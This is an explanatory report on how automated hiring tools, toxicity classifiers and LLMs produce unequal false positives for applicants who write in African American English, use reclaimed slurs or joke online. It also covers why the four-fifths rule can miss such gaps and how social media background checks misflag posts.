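# Unequal false positives when language models screen job applicants

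## How software screens job applicants and what a false positive is

Automated applicant screening uses software to sort job applications before a person reads them, or sometimes without a person reading them at all. Employers have long used applicant tracking systems, which store applications in a database and search them for keywords. Some now add classifiers, which assign a text to a category such as "toxic" or "harmless", and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read, score and write text on instruction. A "screening model" is any LLM or classifier whose output helps decide whether an applicant goes forward.

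A screening model can flag a text or an applicant as a problem, for example as abusive, unprofessional, or written by AI. The flag is a false positive if nothing was wrong with the text. People also use the term more loosely when a scoring model rejects a suitable applicant. Researchers have asked whether these errors more often affect applicants who write in a dialect, learned English as a second language, or joke and use emoji.

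### One application, from form to decision

The *Key findings* on automated recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. About 99% of applicants will not get a place, so the company has good reason to turn most of them down before anyone spends time on them. This section follows one of those applications through the stages of screening. Few employers use every stage, and the order varies.

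The software first checks the applicant's answers to knockout questions, which some employers call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required qualification. Each answer is a yes or a no, and the software passes or fails it according to a rule the employer wrote. Writing style cannot affect the result because the applicant writes no text at this stage.

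Résumé matching comes next, and there is more than one method. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated one that uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The software converts the job description and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close they are to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan kept the closest 10%. No one gives such a system a definition of a good candidate, so it uses closeness to the job description as a proxy.

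An LLM can instead read the résumé and job description together. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hiring-software company Eightfold did this in a test. A parser removed the name, location and phone number from each résumé and sorted the rest into skills, experience and education. The LLM received the masked résumé, the job description and a list of criteria, and returned a score. The researchers then split the applicants at the median score. Masking leaves the applicant's wording in place, and Wilson and Caliskan list word choice among the signals from which a model can infer who someone is.

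*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a design in which the employer specifies the job requirements, the rules that turn an assessment into progress or rejection, and who may grant exceptions. The employer also chooses the form of the answer: pass or fail, a grade, a number, a verdict on each qualification, a choice between two candidates, or a ranking of many. This choice affects the assessment. When Roy and colleagues tried all six forms on 210 résumés with four LLMs, numerical scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and in head-to-head comparisons the order of the two résumés affected which one won.

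If our applicant passes this stage, the next may be a set of questions to answer in writing or on video. Employers told the ICO that they used software to score written answers and interview transcripts. Some also evaluated the language, tone and content of applicants' speech to predict personality types. The software usually scores a transcript of a spoken answer, so a transcription error can make the score wrong. The output is usually a "fit" score. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiters set the weights behind this score, deciding for example how much adaptability or resourcefulness should count.

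The best evidence of how a threshold works in live use comes from a vendor that scored games rather than text. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on short online games. Each model returned a number between 0 and 1. In the vendor's standard analysis, a score above 0.5 means "recommend" and one below means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold. Some employers also saw a "highly recommend" tier, and others saw five bands. The vendor supplied the threshold, and each employer decided what to do with applicants who scored below it.

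An AI-text detector may also check the cover letter or written answers. It estimates whether a language model wrote the text and returns a probability or a label. The vendor typically supplies a default threshold, and the employer decides whether a text that scores above it gets a second look or a rejection.

Software also screens applicants for conduct. A background-screening firm, or the employer itself, gathers the applicant's public social media posts and runs a classifier over them. The classifier typically takes one post at a time, often without the conversation around it, and returns a category (threat, hate speech, sexual content) with a score. The vendor usually sets the score at which a post enters the report. The employer picks the categories and decides how much one flagged post should count against an applicant. Wilson and Caliskan note that employers in the United States must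 tell applicants when they use a background check and when it led to a rejection.

The last step in screening is nominally a human review. In a case study from the ICO, a manager sees each candidate's answers beside a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as fully automated, even though a human clicked the button. This matters for false positives because the applicants who most need a second reading are the least likely to get it. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide for applicants, warns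 that a score below a set threshold may end an application before any recruiter sees it.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is based on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk, not on an audit. Employers with something to hide had no reason to volunteer, so the evidence, if anything, makes employers' practices look better than they are.

### How common the tools are

Estimates of how many employers screen résumés with AI range from about a tenth to nearly a half. The low figure comes from a February 2025 survey by SHRM, the US association for HR professionals. It found that 43% of organisations used AI in HR, 51% of those used it in recruiting, and 44% of those used it to screen résumés, which works out to a little under 10% of all organisations. The high figure comes from an August 2025 survey by Resume.org, a company that offers résumé-building tools. According to HR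 Tech Feed's *Survey*, it found that 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 79% of those used it to review résumés, or 45% of all companies. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a figure in between, from a 2026 Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers. In that poll, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking applications.

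The SHRM numbers are more trustworthy as a count of employers because the sample includes many small organisations and SHRM does not sell screening software. A later SHRM survey, from December 2025, found 39% using AI in HR and 27% using it in recruiting. Official European statistics also show low adoption, with only 20% of EU businesses using AI for any purpose in 2025, according to data.europa.eu.

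The share of employers using AI doesn't show how many applicants encounter it, because big employers receive far more applications than small ones. In the December survey, SHRM found AI in the HR departments of 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*, which draws on a 2026 survey by a hiring-software company, reports that 63% of US job seekers had already faced an AI interview. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% of the employers in another Greenhouse survey used structured AI interviews by November 2026. Greenhouse has an interest in reporting high numbers, but a typical applicant to large firms has probably encountered a screening model.

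The use of detectors and social media checks is much harder to measure. Resume.org found that 63% of companies using AI in hiring used it for "researching applicants", which could mean reading their posts or just looking up a former employer. In the November 2026 Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 90% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. Some of those rejections may have started with a detector and others with a recruiter's hunch, but the survey figures combine them.

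### Telling when the software is wrong

For a conduct filter, "wrong" has a fairly clear meaning. Researchers collect posts, ask people to label each one as toxic or harmless, and compare the labels with the model's flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the model flags:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

A model that flags 30 of 500 harmless posts has a false positive rate of 6%. The calculation excludes toxic posts, whether or not the model catches them. Calculating the rate separately for each group of writers shows whether the errors fall evenly. The rate is unreliable when posts are mislabeled. An annotator who does not know a dialect may label a friendly tease as an insult, and if the model flags it too, its mistake is counted as a correct answer.

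A suitability score has no such key to check it against. The natural test is job performance, but nobody observes that for rejected applicants, so developers use past decisions instead. LinkedIn, for example, trains the recommendation algorithm in its Recruiter product on human recruiters' decisions because it cannot see how candidates perform at work (*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, 2025). Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. By that measure, Eightfold's own model, which was trained on hiring data, beat every general-purpose LLM in the comparison. This shows that the model predicts employers' choices well, but if those choices were unfair to some applicants, a model that matches them can be just as unfair.

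Recruiters are not much better able to spot the errors. In a 2025 Greenhouse survey of 665 US recruiters and hiring managers, reported by HR Dive, only 21% were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people.

Researchers who study scores mostly compare matched texts rather than try to determine the correct score. They change one feature of a text, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes. A correspondence audit does this with whole applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, and Wilson and Caliskan's experiment followed the same logic. A matched-guise test presents the same content in two language varieties and compares the judgements.

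The two varieties that come up most often are African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, and Standard American English (SAE), which US schools and offices expect. Linguists regard them as equals. SAE has a higher social position, but it is no more logical or precise. AAE has its own consistent grammar, which marks some distinctions that SAE leaves to context. In AAE, for example, "she be working late" means that she usually works late, while "she working late" means that she is doing so now, and using one for the other is a mistake.

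A matched pair might therefore consist of "She be closing the store on weekends" and "She usually closes the store on weekends". Both sentences give an employer the same information about the applicant's experience. If one gets a lower score, the wording caused the drop, and we can tell this without knowing the correct score. The comparison doesn't show which score was right, and the difference affects whether the applicant passes only if the threshold lies between the two scores. An employer hiring someone to write formal letters could also reply that command of SAE is part of the job, though that argument is much weaker for a warehouse position.

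### Why a tripled error rate can pass the four-fifths rule

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, as when an employer marks someone down for being Black. Disparate impact is unlawful harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that the job does not justify, and it requires no proof of intent. A filter that applies one rule to everybody but stops more Black applicants raises a question of disparate impact. US law prohibits both, and National Law Review noted in 2026 that the law applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure.

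A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. The usual first measure of impact is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. New York City's mandatory bias audits use this ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines.

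Now suppose a conduct filter reads the posts of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. To keep the sums simple, let every applicant be harmless. The filter wrongly flags 2% of group A and 6% of group B, and a flag means rejection. That is 20 people in one group and 60 in the other, so the false positive rate for group B is three times as high. The selection rates are 98% and 94%, and the impact ratio is

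0.94 ÷ 0.98 = 0.96

which is nowhere near 0.8. For this one filter to breach the rule, group B's selection rate would have to fall below 0.8 × 0.98 = 78.4%. Its false positive rate would have to exceed 21.6%, almost eleven times that of group A.

A pipeline can contain more than one filter, and small losses compound. If each filter has the same error rates and errs independently of the others, the share of a group that passes *n* filters is its selection rate for one filter raised to the power *n*.

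| Filters in a row | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.884 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.831 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.781 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.734 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.690 | 0.78 |

The ratio falls below the threshold only after the sixth filter. By then, the filters have rejected 310 of the 1,000 harmless applicants in group B, compared with 114 in group A.

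The impact ratio doesn't reveal the problem because it compares pass rates, and nearly everyone passes a lenient stage. At a strict stage where 14% of group A and 10% of group B pass, the same gap of four percentage points gives a ratio of 0.71. The ratio also doesn't distinguish wrong rejections from right ones. This filter passes the four-fifths rule even though its every rejection is a mistake, while a filter that rejected only people who had made real threats could fail it.

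The false positive rate does show the tripling, but calculating it requires labels for suitability, which rarely exist. It also doesn't measure consequences, because it counts a flag that sends a file to a careful human reader the same as one that ends the application.

A test of statistical significance catches part of what the ratio lets through. Bommasani and colleagues, following the guidance of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they used

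z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate of both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96, in either direction, is significant. With just 200 applicants in each group, of whom 196 and 188 pass the conduct filter, *z* is 2.04. The difference is real by the usual standard, and the filter still passes the four-fifths rule comfortably.

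Pooling applications across positions can also hide a gap. Across all the pymetrics applications from people who stated their race, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received more than a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

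The same records give reason to doubt the table's assumption of independence. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" from all ten, more than would be expected if the models erred independently. Models from one vendor, using the same stored game results, tended to reject the same people. In the extreme case of the worked example, all six filters would flag exactly the same posts. The selection rates would stay at 98% and 94% however many filters the employer added, and the ratio at 0.96. In group B, 60 people would be rejected, instead of 310 under independence. But if six employers each bought that filter, all six would reject the same 60 people, and each employer would pass the four-fifths rule.

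## Tests of moderation models on dialect and reclaimed words

Calculating a false positive rate requires labelled texts, and content moderation has far more of them than hiring does because social networks have to find abuse among millions of posts. Employers' social media checks use the same kind of classifier on the same kind of text, so results from moderation apply fairly directly to those checks, but less directly to cover letters and interview answers.

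In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined several large collections of labelled posts. According to Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), they found that features of AAE were associated with the label "toxic" in every collection, so a classifier trained on any of them would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. When Sap and colleagues told annotators about racial and dialect differences before labelling began, the bias fell (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, 2022), which suggests that the annotators were responsible for at least part of it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber reported a similar bias in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019).

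### How a mislabelled tweet becomes a flag

An annotator typically sees one tweet, without the surrounding conversation or any information about who wrote it. Someone who doesn't speak AAE may mistake a reclaimed slur (a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection) for an attack and label the tweet offensive. Training fits the classifier to these labels, so if most tweets containing a certain word are labeled offensive, the classifier learns to raise the score whenever that word appears, even where it is harmless.

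The labels in training data can be very lopsided. Harris and colleagues used a well-known set of 24,783 tweets, of which annotators had labelled 19,190, or 77%, as offensive. The definition of "offensive" covered any profanity, harmful or not. A classifier trained on this set gets few examples of tweets that contain a swear word but are labelled clean.

A gap in scores becomes a gap in errors when someone applies the same threshold to every writer. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, scored them at 0.04 and 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, only Detoxify flags the second spelling. At 0.2, both tools flag it. Neither tool flags the first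 spelling at either threshold.

Mislabeling by annotators is unlikely to explain this pair, since few people would label "Cant fuhgit you" as abuse. Ghimire suggests that dialect spellings are rare in the training text, which is mostly in SAE, so a classifier may come to associate unusual wording with profanity, the other unusual thing it learned to detect. Briefing annotators helps if the labels are wrong, but not if the words hardly appear in the training data. A version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias still scored the two spellings at 0.02 and 0.53.

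### Swear words matter more than grammar

AAE differs from SAE in both grammar and vocabulary, and either could cause a filter to flag an applicant's writing. Harris and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They trained two classifiers on different Twitter datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They then took about 6,000 tweets containing swear words, replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, and ran the classifiers again.

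| Training data | Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta and colleagues (2018) | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta and colleagues (2018) | Hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The second classifier's "hate" label, which would do an applicant the most damage, fell by four fifths, the largest relative change.

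Grammar made little difference to how often the first classifier labelled tweets offensive. Harris and colleagues searched the full set for four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be" and multiple negatives. The classifier labelled 28.5% of all the tweets offensive, and between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each grammar group. However, this compared AAE tweets that had a given feature with AAE tweets in general, not with the same sentences in SAE grammar, so it could not reveal a penalty that applied to all AAE tweets. Only 138 tweets had multiple negatives, too few to draw conclusions from.

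The word replacement was also imperfect. When the researchers checked 50 of the edited tweets, 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Some replacements were still mildly rude, such as "butt", and the classifiers still flagged several of those tweets, so the 64% would probably be lower with a cleaner edit. Even so, classifiers like these are much less likely to flag an applicant who posts "he be working out" than one who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur.

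Ghimire's benchmark of toxic-bert, a free and widely used toxicity classifier, fits this pattern. It compared average scores for 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English (SAE). The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times as toxic. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, or 8.8 times as high, but this ratio compares two very small numbers and doesn't show how many tweets would cross a threshold. The averages for threats, which depend less on slang, were almost equal at 0.008 and 0.006.

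The classifier gave more than half of the AAE tweets low toxicity scores, with a median of about 0.05, but a minority with high scores pulled the average up. Ghimire also plotted the share of tweets flagged at each threshold. AAE had the higher share at all but the extreme thresholds, so choosing a different threshold between those extremes would not have closed the gap.

Ghimire calls this share a false positive rate, assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some probably weren't, and the two sets weren't matched for topic or tone. If the AAE sample contained more arguments, part of the gap would reflect what people said. Without matched texts, the benchmark can't support Ghimire's conclusion that the classifier silences one group "for saying the exact same thing in a different dialect".

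### LLMs on dialect

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) used matched texts. They had a small LLM, Llama-3-8B, rewrite 3,000 posts, 600 of them hateful, in five varieties of English. Four LLMs then classified the originals and the rewrites as hateful or not, and the researchers counted how often the classification changed between an original and its rewrite.

For the AAE rewrites, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its verdict on 20.0% of posts and the newer GPT-4-turbo on 8.5%. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 14.4% and the larger Llama-3-70B on 10.1%. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), the published version, tested a slightly different set of models and also found that bigger and newer models changed their verdicts less often. Dialect affected the strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, more than an explicit statement of identity, which changed its verdict on only 2.3% of posts when the prompt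 put "The African-American person said" before the original post.

Flips include hateful posts relabeled "not hateful" as well as false positives, and the 2024 paper is inconsistent about which direction was more common. It reports that harmless posts were more likely to be relabeled hateful in the AAE and Jamaican versions than in the others. But British English caused more flips overall than AAE in three of the four models, which is easier to explain by unfamiliar wording than by prejudice against Black writers.

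The dialect rewrites are a weak point. One British version begins "Blimey, mate, I'm proper gutted", and it changes a wish to shoot some children into a wish to give them a "bashing". A classifier may change its label for that sentence because the threat is milder. Malik and colleagues checked samples and judged the dialect representative, but few people write like this, and some label changes must come from the exaggerated dialect.

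Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, ran a broader test, with five LLMs and 60 varieties across ten groups of languages. They found the models sensitive to dialect, but found a larger problem in how often the models disagreed with human labels. An earlier version by Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, gives detailed figures for three small LLMs. For English, the researchers took short statements about social groups, used a rule-based tool to convert them into ten dialects, and asked each model to rate their toxicity from 1 to 5. They measured consistency as

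consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

The three models scored between 96.1% and 97.8% on English, so changing the dialect shifted accuracy by only two to four percentage points on average. All three were most accurate on the standard variety. Agreement with human ratings averaged about 49% across all the languages.

A gap of two to four points is small, but there are reasons to expect a larger one in use. The conversion tool mainly changes grammar, which also had little effect in Harris and colleagues' study, and adds no slurs or slang. The prompt described the statements as "in various dialects" and instructed the models to consider how dialect affected their judgement, which an ordinary moderation prompt would not do. Accuracy also combines both kinds of error, so it could stay the same if a model flagged more harmless statements in a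 dialect but missed fewer harmful ones.

### The choice of product

Employers and screening firms often buy moderation as a service instead of building a classifier. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. They used existing human-labelled datasets, including Civil Comments, whose texts average 48 words, and HateXplain, whose posts are much shorter. The table shows the share of non-hateful texts each service flagged and the share of hateful texts it missed.

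| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the short posts, a far higher rate than for longer posts. Some of the short posts may have been rude without being hateful, which would make some of the flags understandable. But social media checks cover mostly short posts, where these results suggest wrongful flags are more common.

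Some errors came from the mere mention of a group. In one set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones. When Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the name of a majority group in a sentence with that of a minority, hate scores rose for most minorities. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people and comparatively small for Black people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in these swaps.

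Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, extended the comparison to general-purpose LLMs. They generated over 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into templates, then ran them through seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1.

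The systems gave very different scores to positive sentences containing a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs for Black people, Claude's scores ran from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's moderation service from 0.018 to 0.142. The OpenAI service appeared to flag texts above about 0.40, so it would pass sentences that Claude scored close to the maximum. Fasching and Lelkes class these sentences as hidden hate speech, so they consider Claude's high scores correct. A person who used the word about friends would disagree. An applicant's result could depend on which product the screening firm had bought.

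Both studies varied the group a sentence was about but not the writer's dialect. They are relevant to an applicant who posts about being gay or Jewish, but they don't measure what happens to an AAE speaker whose posts mention no group.

### Reclaimed slurs, with and without instructions

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is the most direct test of reclaimed words. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one each targeting Black people, gay people and women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of posts. The study tested four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four moderation systems. Three of the moderation systems were guard models, which are LLMs trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe.

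The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best score was 0.04. All the systems did best on the slur against women. WildGuard, one of the guard models, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so this test falls outside its purpose, but companies do reuse such models for other tasks.

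The researchers then tried steering the models by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma (a guard model) and OpenAI's moderation service, but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service, when steered, beat the 59% accuracy of answering "reclaimed" every time. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard use fixed categories, so the researchers could not steer them.

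Besides definitions, the new prompt told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. The human annotators had received the same instruction, but the original prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this added information about the writer. A screening model wouldn't normally have that information, and an employer has good reason not to supply an applicant's race.

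ShieldGemma improved the most. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, a measure that combines the share of reclaimed uses a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. But its hate scores fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general drop, not to an improved ability to tell the two apart, and warn that the model will now miss more real abuse. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the model did become slightly better at separating them, though most of the benefit came from flagging less.

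Taken with the results on dialect, this suggests that changes of grammar and spelling affect newer LLMs less than they affected older models, but that newer LLMs still misclassify reclaimed slurs. However, the evidence is older than the studies' publication dates suggest, because GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all came out in 2024. None of the studies measured false positives on the same dialect texts for both an old classifier and a current frontier model.

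### Whether fewer false alarms mean more misses

For a single model, raising the threshold for flagging text can only remove flags, so false alarms fall or stay the same while misses rise or stay the same. Perspective, for example, wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones on one of Hartmann and colleagues' datasets, which consists largely of insults without slurs.

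Comparing models is more informative, because a better model can reduce both kinds of error. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmless, and gave every model the same items.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
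| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Models with fewer false alarms generally missed more harmful items, but there were clear exceptions. Gemma-2-9B had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-5.4-mini had about the same false alarm rate as OLMo-2-7B with far fewer misses. An employer using Llama-3.1-8B could switch models and wrongly flag far fewer people without letting more abuse through. The four guard models in the study all had false alarm rates below the general-purpose average of 32.9%, but two of them missed many of the harmful items (34.5% for LlamaGuard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma).

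Which model is preferable depends on how common harmful posts are and how much a miss costs. Hu expresses the overall cost as

*R* = (1 − *π*) × *FA* + *π* × *λ* × *Miss*

where *FA* is the false alarm rate, *Miss* the miss rate, *π* the share of posts that are harmful, and *λ* the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose 5% of applicants' posts are harmful and both errors cost the same. OLMo-2-7B then has a cost of 0.12 and Qwen2.5-32B one of 0.18, so the employer should prefer OLMo, which lets more than half of the abuse through. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the costs become 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen is the better choice.

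Employers will tend to set *λ* too high, because they bear much of the harm from a miss, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm from a false alarm. An employer might well say that missing a violent threat is ten times as bad as flagging a joke. The formula also uses one false alarm rate for everybody, so even if a model has the lowest overall cost, its mistakes could still be concentrated on AAE speakers. Hu doesn't break the results down by dialect, so we can't tell from them whether this is true of any of these models.

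False alarms also outnumber correct flags when harmful posts are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 posts are harmful, GPT-5.4-mini at the rates in the table would catch about 81 and wrongly flag about 960 harmless ones. The real number of wrong flags should be lower, because Hu's benchmarks include harmless items designed to look suspicious. Still, a screening firm that assumes every flag is correct would be wrong about most flagged posts.

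### From tweets to job applications

Most of this evidence concerns casual writing. People swear less in cover letters than on Twitter, and they almost never use reclaimed slurs in them. Since those words caused much of the error gap in Harris and colleagues' study, the gap should be much smaller for application documents than for social media posts. Resende and colleagues offer some support for this. They ran six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of interviews, and tested whether AAE expressions raised the scores after controlling for grammar and other features of the language. The bias was weaker in the interviews than in the online material, but still present. Linguists had recorded those interviews for research, and a job interview is probably more formal still.

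A screening model may also produce scores other than toxicity. A transcript could pass a toxicity filter and still get a low mark for professionalism or communication, and these benchmarks didn't test for that.

The larger uncertainty is who wrote the texts. Ghimire, like Harris and colleagues, used a model that estimates from a tweet's wording how likely it is to be AAE. One item in Ghimire's AAE sample is just "Smh", short for "shaking my head", which the model rated 90% likely to be AAE. Harris and colleagues note that some of the writers may not have been Black. Even the community annotators in Chance and Chang's study had to assume that the author belonged to their community.

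This method probably exaggerates the gap for an ordinary speaker. The researchers kept only tweets with a probability above 80% or 90%, which selected the ones with the most distinctive wording, and toxicity classifiers penalise some of that wording. Many AAE speakers write posts with one or two dialect features, or none, and such posts would rarely have been included in either sample.

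## Jokes, irony and emoji in social media checks on applicants

Jokes are hard for classifiers because their literal meaning differs from their intended one, and many contain swear words and slang that raise toxicity scores. Social media checks on applicants pick up a lot of this writing because people wrote the posts for friends, sometimes years before applying for the job.

### How a check works

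Fama, a US screening company, describes its process in *How Does a Social Media Background Check Work?* After the applicant consents in writing, Fama finds their profiles using at least three identifiers, such as name, location and email. It searches more than 10,000 public sources and limits the check to the past seven years. Software sorts the text, images and video into risk categories, and analysts review every item it flags. The employer receives screenshots of the flagged posts on a timeline, with information about protected traits removed.

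Asurint, a background-check company that offers Fama's product, lists eight categories: harassment, intolerance, sex, violence, threats, crime, cannabis and other drugs. Bad language isn't among them, but employers can add their own keywords or drop a category. In HCM Technology Report's *Fama CEO Ben Mones on the Technology of Background Checks*, Fama's chief executive gives the example of a client hiring in California that doesn't care about cannabis. Mones says Fama doesn't score people and only flags content that matches the employer's criteria, according to Asurint's *Social Media Screening in Recruitment*.

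Ferretly, a competitor, asks the employer for a name and an email address, collects consent itself, scans eight platforms and promises a report in under five minutes. Its analysts "clear false positives", typically within 24 hours, when a client uses them. Human review therefore appears optional, and a five-minute report has probably had none. At its launch, Ferretly (2019) listed toxic or obscene language among 12 risk classes. It now advertises 14 "contextual" categories and claims "We don't flag words", although the same page offers keyword-based analysis. Another seller still reports profanity, according to *Background Investigations*, a listing in SHRM's vendor directory.

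Fama's *FAQ* claims that human review "eliminates false positives" and that the company doesn't flag jokes misread out of context. It gives no error rate to support either claim.

### The Fama report on Kai Moore

The best-known complaint about these checks came from a worker, Kai Moore, in 2020. Rebecca Heilweil of the news site Recode interviewed Moore for an article that Low (2020) reposted as *Post-Covid Job Applicants May Be Subject To AI Background Checks*. Moore already had the job, but their employer had switched payroll systems and was running background checks on its staff again.

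Fama's report was 300 pages long and covered Moore's tweets, retweets and likes. Fama flagged a liked post containing the phrase "Big Dick Energy" for sexism and bigotry. It flagged another for "language" because it mentioned hell in a discussion of religion and LGBTQ identity. It also labelled liked tweets about alcohol "bad". Fama gave Moore an overall rating of "consider" instead of "clear". The employer told Moore that their job was not at risk.

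BetaNews' *The surprising state of social media background checks in 2020* describes what seems to be the same report, and adds that Fama flagged the words "trans" and "cis" as bad language and labelled some ironic tweets "positive". The article presents the worker as a job applicant, but its author edits a rival screening firm's website. Heilweil's account is more reliable because it draws on an interview with Moore. Seitz, in *'They're spending a lot of money on this software'*, describes a TikTok video of a 300-page Fama report, probably Moore's, in which a cynical remark about billionaires giving to charity is labelled "good". Moore said the software was "a keyword search", which would explain why it wrongly applied both "bad" and "good" labels.

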